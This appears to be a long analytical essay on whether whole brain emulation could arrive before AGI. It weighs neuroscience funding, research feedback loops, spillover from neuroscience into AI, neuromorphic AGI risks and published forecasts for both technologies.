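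A small field can still have a strong money loop if good results bring in more funding. The recent history of the BRAIN Initiative, the main US programme for new neuroscience tools, suggests that they don't reliably do so. Its budget fell from a peak of $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in fiscal year 2025, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*. Between those years, researchers completed the map of the female fly's brain, one of the field's greatest successes.

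The budget has since partly recovered. The Society for Neuroscience bulletin *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) gives $429 million for fiscal 2026. But nearly all of the increase was already scheduled under the 21st Century Cures Act, which The Transmitter reports provided $195 million for 2026, up from $91 million the year before. That funding ends after fiscal 2026, which will leave about $234 million unless Congress replaces it. The Transmitter also describes a letter in which 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million. Most of this money would not go to emulation, since the programme also pays for work on therapies, human neuroscience and shared databases.

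Public funding can grow for a long time, but it grows more slowly than the inputs to AI research. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) found that neuroscience funding from the US National Institutes of Health more than doubled between 2008 and 2024. Doubling in 16 years takes growth of 4.4 per cent a year, while AI companies have been roughly tripling their research inputs annually. In a small survey for the same article, neuroscientists said that about 60 per cent of their funding came from governments.

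Private investors are more interested in brain-computer interfaces, devices that let a brain communicate with a machine. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion in funding and commitments for 31 companies in the field since 2011, including $400 million for Science Corporation in November 2026. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, started the year with $252 million from investors including OpenAI.

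These companies could create a commercial feedback loop that might also help emulation. Sales of implants to people with paralysis could pay for better electrodes, which neuroscientists could then use to record more neurons. But the overlap is limited, because implanted electrodes usually record up to about a thousand neurons, and moving a cursor doesn't require a recording of the whole brain or a map of its wiring. Merge hopes to avoid implants in brain tissue by using molecules and ultrasound, which might eventually suit emulation better, but the company says it is thinking "in decades rather than years".

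Some money went to brain models in 2026, including to Eon Systems, the startup that claimed to have emulated a fly, and to a new Stanford effort that plans to build a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) says that scientists will spend five years collecting data to train the model, and that doubts remain about whether it is feasible or would be useful. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the model would be a simulation unless it also reproduced the causes of brain activity. Even so, the project could bring people and data into the field.

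### Emulated neuroscientists

A working human emulation could do research, including research on emulation. This feedback loop could be strong, because if emulations needed less compute, the same chips could run more emulated researchers, who could look for ways to reduce the compute further. Fully automated AI research would have the same kind of loop. Reducing the compute is also largely a software problem, so the emulated researchers would not have to wait for work on brain tissue.

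The first emulations would be very expensive researchers. The sceptical memo's central estimate is that one emulation has to keep about two million gigabytes of synapse data in memory. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need roughly 20,000 of them. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The BRAIN Initiative's entire 2026 budget would pay for about 15 months of one emulation.

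Spending more would not make the emulation much faster. It advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish each step before any can start the next. Each chip needs about 11 microseconds to update its 4.3 million neurons. At five times human speed, it would have 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times human speed, it would have only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough even for the update.

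These limits would keep the number of emulated researchers small. The memo estimates that the world's stock of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so 1 per cent of them could run 20 emulations. Running at five times human speed and working human hours, these would do the work of about 100 people for $7 billion a year. The chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Unless the research specifically needed a human mind, AI would probably be better value for money.

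The essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* is much more optimistic about fast emulations. It describes a sealed chamber in which a year passes for every day outside. Human researchers would gain surprisingly little from it, because they would age, run out of supplies and be unable to consult anyone. An emulation running 365 times as fast as a person would avoid most of these problems. It could communicate with the outside world, switch tasks while it waited, and earn a dozen doctorates without aging.

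The essay accepts that physical steps would still limit it. An emulated neuroscientist running at that speed would experience a two-month wait for neurons to mature in a dish as 60 years. She could work on something else or slow herself down, but the result would arrive no sooner. The benefit would therefore be greatest in modelling and software.

The essay's speed-up of 365 and the memo's limit of about five don't necessarily conflict, because the essay assumes considerable optimisation and the memo describes early emulations. Costs could also fall a long way. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate from 2020 of the computing needed to match the brain's cognitive work is about a thousandth of what the memo's detailed simulation uses. If researchers found a simpler model that cut both memory and computing by that factor, an hour would cost $40, less than many professionals charge. But nobody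 knows whether such a model would still behave like the original person over months or years.

The essay also answers the objection that specialised AI would outcompete emulations. As AI tools get faster, the person using them accounts for more of the time a job takes, so replacing that person with even a slightly faster mind becomes valuable. This is a good reason to expect demand for general intelligence that runs on computers, but a weaker reason to expect demand for emulations, because de novo AGI could use the same tools and would probably cost less.

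This loop could not help produce the first human emulation, however strong it became, because a fish or fly emulation cannot plan an experiment. It matters for how much emulations could achieve once they existed, but it does not help supporters get them built before AGI.

### Is neuroscience weakly compounding?

I would replace "non-compounding" in premise 3 with "weakly compounding". The data loop already works, and small emulations may add another within a decade. But I see no sign in the published results of a loop nearly strong enough to sustain acceleration, and the one loop whose strength can be roughly calculated is very weak.

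A weak loop could still make some difference. If AI improves at a steady rate and emulation tools don't speed it up, the tools' long-run growth rate is proportional to 1/(1−*q*). Raising *q* from 0 to 0.2 would increase that rate by a quarter, and raising it to 0.5 would double it. But *q* also reflects how much harder the remaining problems get. If they get harder quickly, *q* could be zero or negative even with all these loops running, and emulation would fall behind faster than premise 3 implies.

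Nobody has measured *q*, but connectomics teams could measure part of it. They could retrain one tracing network after each new map, without changing its design, and record how many hours of proofreading the next map of the same species needs. Any reduction in hours would then come from neuroscience's own data rather than from better AI. If the hours fell by much more than 14 per cent each time the data doubled, the loop would be stronger than the benchmark results suggest.

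## Do advances in neuroscience speed up AI?

Neuroscience could also speed itself up indirectly. If a discovery about the brain led to a better AI algorithm, neuroscientists would soon have better AI tools, and premise 3 would fail for another reason. But the same algorithm would also speed up AI, which emulation is supposed to arrive before. In the equations for two fields, φ is this spillover from neuroscience to AI, and a larger φ leaves emulation further behind.

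### Could partial success produce AGI first?

Research meant for emulation might first produce a different kind of AGI, which Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, calls neuromorphic AGI. Its builders would use certain key features of the human brain's design, but the machine would not resemble any particular person. By the definition used so far, this is a kind of de novo AGI, but Eth treats it separately because it shares so much research with emulation.

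Eth follows Bostrom in thinking that neuromorphic AGI would be more dangerous than either brain emulation or a machine designed from scratch. It would be messier than a designed machine, so people would find it harder to give it the values they chose. It would also lack the compassion that a faithful copy of a person should have. Eth suggests that expected safety follows a J-shaped curve, first falling and then rising steeply as AI becomes more similar to the human brain.

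Neuromorphic AGI also needs less neuroscience than emulation does. Its builders want general principles, and they can invent an algorithm for any part of the brain they don't understand. Emulation requires the details, and Eth doubts that anyone can get them without nanoscale probes that record inside living tissue. Such probes did not exist when he wrote. If knowledge of the brain advances faster than the tools for recording from it, neuromorphic AGI gets closer, but emulation may not.

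*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* applies this worry to emulation projects themselves. It defines a partial emulation as anything that puts some of what makes human brains powerful into a computer, even if it cannot speak or think. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron could count. The essay argues that researchers will produce partial emulations first, because some parts of the brain are much easier to measure and model than others, and that AI developers will then train these parts to do useful work. For example, someone might make an emulated mouse cortex many times larger and train it without waiting for the human version. The essay concludes that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be "quite bad".

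A project could try to keep everything secret until it had finished, but according to the essay this is implausible for research that takes many years. It could also try to copy brains without understanding them, but anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, and could probably do so well before the whole brain worked. Leaving out the rules of learning would withhold the most valuable part from AI developers, but the copy might then behave like a person for only half a minute and, on the essay's account, be about as useful as existing language models.

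This argument is strongest against people who want emulations for their abilities. If an emulated person could do something that no AI can, researchers must have put that ability into a computer, and parts of it probably worked before the emulation was finished. The argument is weaker against people who want emulations for their values. An emulation could be more trustworthy than the AI of its day without being cleverer, and its unfinished parts would then offer AI developers little they did not already have.

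### Does the kind of research matter?

Steven Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate a whole human would probably make brain-like AGI possible first. But he doesn't think all of such a project's work is equally dangerous, and he is enthusiastic about connectomics in particular.

Byrnes thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms, which AI developers could use. The hypothalamus and brainstem do other jobs, such as generating the innate drives behind hunger, loneliness and compassion. If researchers work out the learning algorithms first, people will be able to build powerful machines without knowing how to make them care about anyone. So Byrnes would like researchers to understand the drives first, ideally long before the learning algorithms.

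Wiring maps should help more with the drives than with the cortex. A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned, much as the parameters of a trained neural network do, and reveals little about how the animal learned it. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades and already have a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, so Byrnes expects another map to add little. He says the drives depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, and at that pace the work would take centuries. A map would help them decide which groups to study, though it would not by itself identify the circuit for compassion.

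*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts this view "a little bit", but its author suspects that any research that could lead to a true emulation will also produce powerful parts along the way.

One result suggests that wiring maps could help AI directly. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, which relays an article in WIRED, recent research found that the fruit fly's neural network is ten times as efficient as the transformers used in language models. If that held for general tasks, maps would be less harmless than Byrnes thinks. But the article gives neither the task nor the measure of efficiency, and a small circuit that evolved for one job could easily beat a general-purpose design at that job.

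Byrnes's distinction supports connectomics more than it supports the emulation-first plan. An emulation that cannot learn is of limited use, so its builders need the rules of learning as well as a map, and Byrnes hopes people will discover those rules late. Byrnes thinks that even if researchers had already stored a complete human wiring map when they came to understand the brain's algorithms, emulation would still lose to brain-like AGI, though it might come close to a tie. AGI developers could replace any part they did not understand with an artificial component, whereas emulators would have to get that part right and might need measurements the map did not include.

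Brain emulation researchers might learn how each synapse changes without learning what the cortex as a whole computes. AI researchers are in a similar position with language models. They can read every number inside one and still cannot explain much of what it does. This lack of understanding offers only limited protection against emulation research speeding up AI, because developers could train a copied piece of cortex without being able to explain it.

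### What has AI taken from neuroscience?

The idea of an artificial neural network came from biology, but AI has borrowed little since. In an appendix, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* classifies 20 major inventions in deep learning by how much they owe to neuroscience. It counts neuroscience as a direct cause of only two: the neural network itself, dated to 1958, and the convolutional network of 1989, which recognises images by passing small detectors over them. Five more have a weak connection, meaning engineers or mathematicians would plausibly have found them anyway, and the other 13 have no connection.

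Even the famous examples of neuroscience helping AI are doubtful. A convolutional network uses the same detector everywhere in an image, so many artificial neurons share one set of connection strengths, which is biologically implausible. Another common example is temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from changes in its own predictions of reward. Richard Sutton developed it in 1988 from psychology and mathematics. Nine years later, Wolfram Schultz discovered that dopamine neurons behave similarly, so in this case AI helped explain the brain. The memo cites Samuel Gershman's argument that ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

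The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 seem to have taken almost nothing from neuroscience beyond the original idea. The memo finds no meaningful influence on the transformer, on training with human feedback, or on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model at a time. Attention, the transformer's central operation, is one of the five weak cases.

Counting inventions is flawed because it gives a better training method the same weight as the neural network, on which nearly everything else in the list depends. But AI has already benefited from the neural network, and φ depends on how much the next discovery about the brain would help.

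*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that AI has gained little from neuroscience, but attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress so far. It argues that a project close to a true emulation would have far more to offer. This is plausible, and if it is right, history is a poor guide to whether neuroscience will speed up AI. But it also means that no past record could count against the argument. The harm it predicts would come mainly from a project much more successful than any that exists.

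### Would $100 million bring AGI forward by only a day?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is the only source here that quantifies how much neuroscience speeds up AI. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation multiplies neuroscience's contribution to AI progress by the share of relevant neuroscience the money would fund.

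| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's contribution to AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience funding | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AGI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

In the central case, a year of neuroscience brings AGI forward by 3 per cent of a year, or 11 days, and 7 per cent of 11 days is 0.8 of a day. This result doesn't depend on the time left until AGI. If the wait is longer, the $100 million is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done before AGI, but neuroscience also contributes to more years of AI progress, and the two effects cancel out.

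The 3 per cent comes partly from the list of inventions and partly from spending. Neuroscience research on how brains compute receives about 2 per cent as much money as AI research and development. According to the memo, if this research helped AI much more than its share of spending suggests, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding it. But the lack of company funding is weak evidence about how much the research helps, because neuroscientists usually publish their findings. A company that funded them would share the benefit with its rivals, so it might decline to fund even very useful research.

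The memo's funding figures are also inconsistent. It puts annual funding for the relevant neuroscience at $1–2 billion in the calculation and $2–4 billion in the comparison with AI spending, and elsewhere gives $0.5 billion for basic neuroscience. These differences matter little, because the central estimate would be about two days with $0.5 billion and about a quarter of a day with $4 billion.

An average effect of one day could reflect a small chance of a much larger effect. The memo considers a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight that brings AGI forward by five years. At $1.4 billion a year, a $100 million donation is 0.7 per cent of a decade's funding. If each dollar is equally likely to produce the insight, the donation has about one chance in 700 of bringing AGI forward by five years. The average effect is still under three days, but someone worried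 about catastrophe might care more about the possible five years than the average.

The most questionable assumption is that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience. People who fear partial emulations think emulation spending helps far more, because emulation research focuses on the mechanisms that produce intelligence. If it helped AI ten times as much, the central estimate would rise to eight days.

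A hundred million dollars is also a small part of the cost of the first human emulation, which Schons optimistically estimates at tens of billions. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $20 billion would bring AGI forward by about five months. It might grow faster than that, since researchers would learn the most from the later stages of a successful project.

Whether a one-day speedup of AGI hurts the emulation-first plan depends on how much the same money speeds up emulation. In the earlier example, AGI is 10 years away and emulation is 30. Because the plan depends on the ratio of these times, bringing AGI forward by one day would cancel out bringing emulation forward by three. A gift of $100 million equals several years of the world's present spending on emulation, so it would probably bring emulation forward by more than three days. On the memo's figures, the spillover is therefore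 a poor reason for supporters of emulation to withhold their money.

### What if AI stalls without the brain?

Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote brain emulation, expects neuroscience to matter more if today's AI methods stop producing progress. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) builds on Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AI is relying on gains it can make only once. Companies have gone from spending millions on a model to spending billions, and chip makers have redesigned their chips for AI. Neither can continue at the same pace for long. Koene argues that if AGI has not arrived by the time a computing cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion, building bigger models will not be worth the money. Progress will then depend on new insights, which "may very well have to come from the human brain".

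Koene recommends emulation over neuroscience in general because he thinks the insights lie in how different parts of the brain work together. A laboratory that studies only the visual cortex would miss them. Detailed scans of one brain would also let researchers follow a single thought through its circuits instead of inferring causes from correlations.

A stall alone would not establish Koene's conclusion, because any new ideas AI needed could come from engineers and mathematicians, as most have before. The Epoch index has also kept rising, so there is no sign of a stall so far. But Koene wrote that it would take a few years to find out, and the clusters he had in mind are only now becoming possible.

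Some investors are already funding neuroscience as a source of AI. The largest recent investment went to Flourish, a startup that reportedly raised $500M in a round backed by Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, 2026). According to *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*, Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams founded the company to find the fundamental algorithm of thought through biological experiments. They hope to build AI that uses less energy and keeps learning after its initial training. RBC-Ukraine reports that Flourish is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, which it describes as the basic computing units of the cortex. The company expects a full counterpart to the human brain to take 7 to 10 years, but is already designing a memory system modelled on the hippocampus.

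Flourish's $500 million is more than the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget, but at most half a per cent of what the world spends on AI research in a year. At the memo's average rate, spending that much on neuroscience would bring AGI forward by about four days, so the investors must think this research will speed up AGI far more per dollar than most neuroscience. They could be right, but raising money is not evidence that the method works.

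### Does the spillover help or hurt emulation?

If the memo's figure of 3 per cent is right, φ is roughly 0.03 and the spillover hardly matters. With ψ at 0.5 and *q* at 0, the two fields could accelerate together only if AI's own exponent *p* were above 0.985, and AI would then almost be accelerating by itself. Emulation tools would grow about 3 per cent more slowly relative to AI than with no spillover. Premise 3 would be false in principle, but the asymmetry would be practically unchanged.

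If Eth and those who fear partial emulations are right, advances in neuroscience do eventually speed up neuroscience by improving AI. This weakens premise 3 and leaves the plan worse off, because the discoveries that would finally speed up emulation would produce neuromorphic AGI first, and the closer an emulation project came to success, the more it would advance AGI development.

Byrnes's view implies that wiring maps would speed up AI a little and research on learning would speed it up a lot. Better maps would therefore slightly improve emulation's chances of arriving first, but the remaining work would still favour AGI. The maps might still be worth having, because they could help people make AGI safer if it arrived before emulation.

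Koene's scenario starts out the most favourable to emulation, because a stall in AGI progress would give neuroscientists time to catch up. But he values emulation research as a way to restart that progress. If it did, φ would be large just when emulation researchers most needed the stall to continue, and the result would probably be the neuromorphic AGI that Eth fears. Emulation would come first only if researchers could finish it before anyone applied their findings to AGI.

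## Can emulation arrive first if AI speeds up both fields?

A field that gets less help from AI can still finish first if it has less work left. Almost everyone who has compared the two fields thinks emulation needs much more work than AGI, so emulation research would have to move faster than AGI research for emulation to arrive first.

Suppose that, at today's pace, AGI needs *W*ₐ more years of work and emulation needs *W*ₙ. A field running at three times today's pace does three years of this work in each calendar year. If AGI arrives after *T* calendar years, AI research has averaged *W*ₐ/*T* times today's pace. For emulation to arrive first, emulation research must average at least *W*ₙ/*T* times today's pace over the same period. Its average speed-up must therefore be at least *W*ₙ/*W*ₐ times AI's.

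Only work done before AGI arrives can help emulation arrive first, so even a very large speed-up in the last few months adds little.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that *W*ₐ is 10 and *W*ₙ is 40, and that the speed of AI research grows as e^(0.2*t*), where *t* is the time in years. That is growth of 22 per cent a year. It need not mean that AI's feedback loop sustains itself, because extra chips and researchers also speed up the work. After *T* years, AI researchers have completed

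(e^(0.2*T*) − 1)/0.2

years of work at today's pace. This equals 10 when e^(0.2*T*) is 3, so AGI arrives after about 5.5 years.

If emulation sped up at the same rate, it would arrive after 11 years instead of 40. The gap between AGI and emulation would shrink from 30 years to 5.5, but AGI would still come first.

If emulation research runs at four times today's pace from the first day, it will have completed 22 of its 40 years of work when AGI arrives. It would have needed an average speed-up of 7.3 to finish in time. If AI research had stayed at its present speed, a fourfold speed-up would have produced a tie after 10 years. Emulation falls this far short even though AI research is only three times as fast as today by the end of the example.

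It is also generous to assume that work starts at four times today's pace, because laboratories take time to adopt new tools. If the fourfold speed-up began halfway through the period, emulation researchers would complete less than 14 years' worth of the 40 years of work. If their pace instead grew steadily from today's level, it would have to grow by 79 per cent a year, reaching 24 times today's pace, for them to finish in time. Some steps cannot be shortened, so even if AI did everything else instantly, emulation could arrive in time only if those steps made up no more than 5.5 of the 40 years.

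The table changes how quickly AI research accelerates and keeps everything else the same.

| Yearly growth in the speed of AI research | AGI arrives after | Emulation work completed at four times today's pace | Average speed-up emulation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| 11% | 6.9 years | 28 years | 5.8 |
| 22% | 5.5 years | 22 years | 7.3 |
| 65% | 3.6 years | 14 years | 11 |
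| 172% | 2.4 years | 10 years | 17 |

The amount of work each field has left matters just as much. With AI research accelerating by 22 per cent a year, doubling *W*ₐ to 20 would delay AGI to about eight years from now. By then emulation, at four times today's pace, would have completed 32 of its 40 years of work. At the same speeds, if *W*ₙ were 20 and *W*ₐ still 10, emulation would arrive about six months before AGI.

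*W*ₙ is very hard to estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal, and researchers still don't know which biological details an emulation needs. Because the project depends on discoveries nobody has made, it has no definite length at any pace of research.

### When do researchers expect emulation?

In what he calls an optimistic forecast, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, if researchers first succeed with a fly or a young fish. He adds that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay a human emulation until almost the end of the century. He also says either could easily cost ten times as much as he expects.

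Even the early date requires much cheaper brain mapping. Schons budgets tens of billions of dollars for the first human emulation, but he estimates that the wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of mapping falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $86 billion. A $1 billion map would require a price of about a cent per neuron.

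The US National Institutes of Health aims to have the infrastructure for a complete map of the mouse brain by 2033, and the McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years for the map itself. If that is right, mouse modellers would also have little of the 2030s left to turn the map into a working emulation.

Schons's human emulation would also fall short of what the emulation-first plan needs, because it would combine data from many people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* adds that forecasts for the 2040s are generally about simulating a brain for a few seconds, with fixed connections. A copy of a trusted person that could work for months would presumably come later.

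Older forecasts were no more encouraging. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that Anders Sandberg's median date for emulation was 2064 and that the economist Robin Hanson guessed it would arrive within a century. It also describes davidad's plan to achieve emulation by 2040, which is a target rather than a prediction. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says only that human emulation is probably a few decades away.

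### When do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasts for AGI differ by more than 20 years. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave median dates for an "Automated Coder", meaning AI that codes so well that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

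Their AGI milestone comes later and requires an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The update moved their medians for it about a year and a half earlier. In August 2025, Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives it as December 2030 in January 2026, so by April it was about mid-2029. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* read the same date from its chart. Those are large shifts within eight months for something he expects in about three years.

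In its next update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates only slightly earlier. It also clarified that the dates assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible, without pauses in development.

That update included a simple way to predict the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 100 per cent, and that this gain doubles every five months. He equates the Automated Coder with a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 1,900 per cent, which this trend would reach in about 21 months. If programmers were now only 1.2 times as fast, it would take 33 months. The forecast depends more on the doubling time than on this starting point, and the doubling time is less certain because it is based on staff surveys and researchers' impressions. Brendan Halstead, the update's third forecaster, gives the Automated Coder a 60 per cent chance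 of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035.

A larger panel expects AGI much later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

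The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that would happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Combined with the 80 per cent chance of it happening at all, the experts' dates imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

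The forecasts of 2029 and 2050 differ mainly because the two groups disagree about how fast AI will advance, more than because they define AGI differently. Kokotajlo's AGI has to match top experts, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, as the panel requires, but the panel's AGI also has to be affordable and on sale.

One early result suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. The panel predicted that, by the end of 2026, the best AI would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so AI had nearly reached the predicted level with more than seven months to go. This gives some reason to expect AGI before the panel's median of 2050, but it doesn't refute that forecast, because the hardest obstacles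 to AGI may have little to do with software tasks.

### Which forecasts leave the race open?

Forecasters' dates already include the help they expect from AI, so they can be compared directly. The table shows the forecast wait for emulation divided by the wait for AGI, both counted from October 2026. If the ratio is above 1, emulation research would have to average that many times its forecast pace for emulation to arrive at the same time as AGI. If the ratio is below 1, emulation is forecast to arrive first.

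| | AGI in mid-2029 | AGI in 2039 | AGI in 2050 | AGI in 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation in 2040 | 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Emulation in 2048 | 8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Emulation in 2064 | 14 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Emulation in 2068 | 15 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The four emulation dates are davidad's target, Schons's optimistic forecast, Sandberg's median, and Schons's forecast with a delay of 20 years. If Kokotajlo is right about AGI, emulation arrives after AGI in all four cases, even if emulation researchers work several times as fast as expected. If AGI comes in 2050, emulation arrives about two years earlier under Schons's optimistic forecast and 14 years later under Sandberg's median.

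So emulation could arrive first only if AGI takes decades. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* says there is "essentially no overlap" between forecasts for emulation and AGI, and that everyone who has thought about it seems to agree. That is too strong. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, but the panel's median is later than that. AISafety.info also reports that, as of 2024, Hanson still believed emulations would arrive before any other cheap form of AGI.

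The pairs that favour emulation are less likely than the table might suggest, because they compare an optimistic date for emulation with a median date for AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that emulation has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. The panel's figures give about a 60 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. If the two were independent, the chance of having emulation but not AGI in 2050 would be about 12 per cent.

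The two dates are probably not independent. If AGI takes until 2050 because AI tools improve slowly, neuroscientists will have worse tools too, and Schons's date for emulation will be harder to meet. Emulation would be more likely to arrive first if AI became very good at science but then stopped short of AGI for other reasons.

### How long would emulation take after AGI?

If AGI comes first, emulation could follow much sooner than these forecasts imply. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the work into three steps and estimates that emulation would take at least six months and could "easily" take more than a year. The estimate assumes that AI can already remove every delay except the physical work, so the wait after the first, weaker AGI could be longer.

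| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how neurons respond and learn | 3–12 months | Growing two to four batches of neurons, each of which needs one to three months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Scanning at least one mouse brain, running the model, comparing its behaviour with real mice and correcting mistakes |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging the tissue, then reconstructing the wiring |

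Most of these steps have to happen in order. Researchers cannot test a mouse emulation until they know roughly how its neurons behave, and they would be reckless to destroy a person's brain before the method had worked on a mouse. The shortest times add up to seven months and the longest to 20, so finishing in six months would require some steps to overlap.

The low figure for the first step depends on AI being able to work out the rules of learning by simulating molecules. Researchers may then need only two batches of neurons, one to derive the rules and one to check them. Otherwise they may need three or four. Nobody knows how many measurements this would take. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. More measurements need not take longer, because laboratories can grow the neurons side by side.

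Scanning a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years with the ordinary light microscopes that researchers now use for expansion microscopy. Faster microscopes could reduce this to 16,000, but they do not yet have the resolution to trace every neuron. Even if engineers solved that problem, a three-month scan would need 64,000 of them, and manufacturers now build only a few hundred comparable instruments a year. According to the memo, they are simple enough to mass-produce while the neuron experiments are under way, and its six-month figure assumes about $10 billion of spending on equipment. More money and robots could not shorten the scan to days, because the chemical preparation alone takes several weeks.

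X-rays might avoid the need to slice the brain. A participant in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* cites Logan Collins's estimate that X-rays from a particle accelerator could scan a whole human brain in about a year. The sceptical memo says the job would take millions of years at the speed researchers have demonstrated so far. Even if Collins is right, a year is longer than the two to four months the memo allows for scanning. According to the memo, a superintelligent AI probably couldn't read a living brain instead, because it would have to get millions of gigabytes of detail out through the tissue without damaging it.

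The memo's time for testing seems optimistic to me. It allows one or two rounds of correction on mice, whereas the zebrafish team needed hundreds of attempts to record and map one larva. AI would avoid many of those failures, but a cautious project might also want to test on monkeys before trying a person. Two to four months with mice would tell us little about whether a human emulation stays sane for years. At the memo's top speed of five times human pace, an emulated person would take a year to live through five years.

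The memo's estimate is much shorter than Amodei's forecast for uploading, but it is useful as a lower limit because it includes only the time for known physical steps.

In the memo's judgement, emulation research done before AGI would bring emulation forward very little. Its guesses for the time saved by the whole field's work are half a month if AGI is three years away, one month if it is five, and three months if it is 20. AI would quickly redo most of the analysis, and an early brain map might lack the molecular details that a working model needs. In the example above, emulation researchers complete 22 years' worth of work before AGI arrives, but by these guesses, that work would bring emulation forward by only about three months.

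If Kokotajlo's median for AGI and the memo's estimate were both right, the first human emulation could arrive in 2030 or 2031, almost two decades before Schons's optimistic date. It would still come too late to be the first human-level machine intelligence. AI developers would have the same year to improve their own systems, and according to the memo, AI is unlikely to stop advancing just when it becomes good enough to build emulations. Unless developers paused, AI would probably be much more capable than the first AGI by the time the first person was emulated.

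## What could change the order of arrival?

Most forecasts have AI arriving before emulation, but emulation's supporters could try to change the order by directing AI tools at emulation's bottlenecks, starting the slow physical work early, slowing down AI, or funding only the neuroscience that helps emulation more than it helps AI.

The earlier example with invented numbers helps compare these efforts. In it, AGI arrives after 5.5 years, when emulation researchers working at four times today's pace have finished 22 of their 40 years of work. For emulation to arrive first, something has to make up the other 18 years of work.

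### Aiming AI tools at the bottlenecks

Better tools raise emulation's speed-up. General progress in AI will produce some of them anyway, so a special effort matters only if it delivers particular tools sooner. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that it could, because markets take time to develop useful applications and neglect some of them. Extra effort might bring an obviously profitable application forward by only a few weeks or months, but a neglected one by many months or even years. The paper discusses tools such as AI forecasters and automated safety research, not emulation, but emulation is neglected in the same way because hardly anyone would pay for its early results.

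Forethought suggests collecting specialised data, building software around existing models, persuading whoever controls computing power to set some aside, and removing obstacles unrelated to AI. For emulation, the data could include laboratory notes on failed experiments. For example, a future AI system could learn from the zebrafish team's many failed attempts only if someone had written them down.

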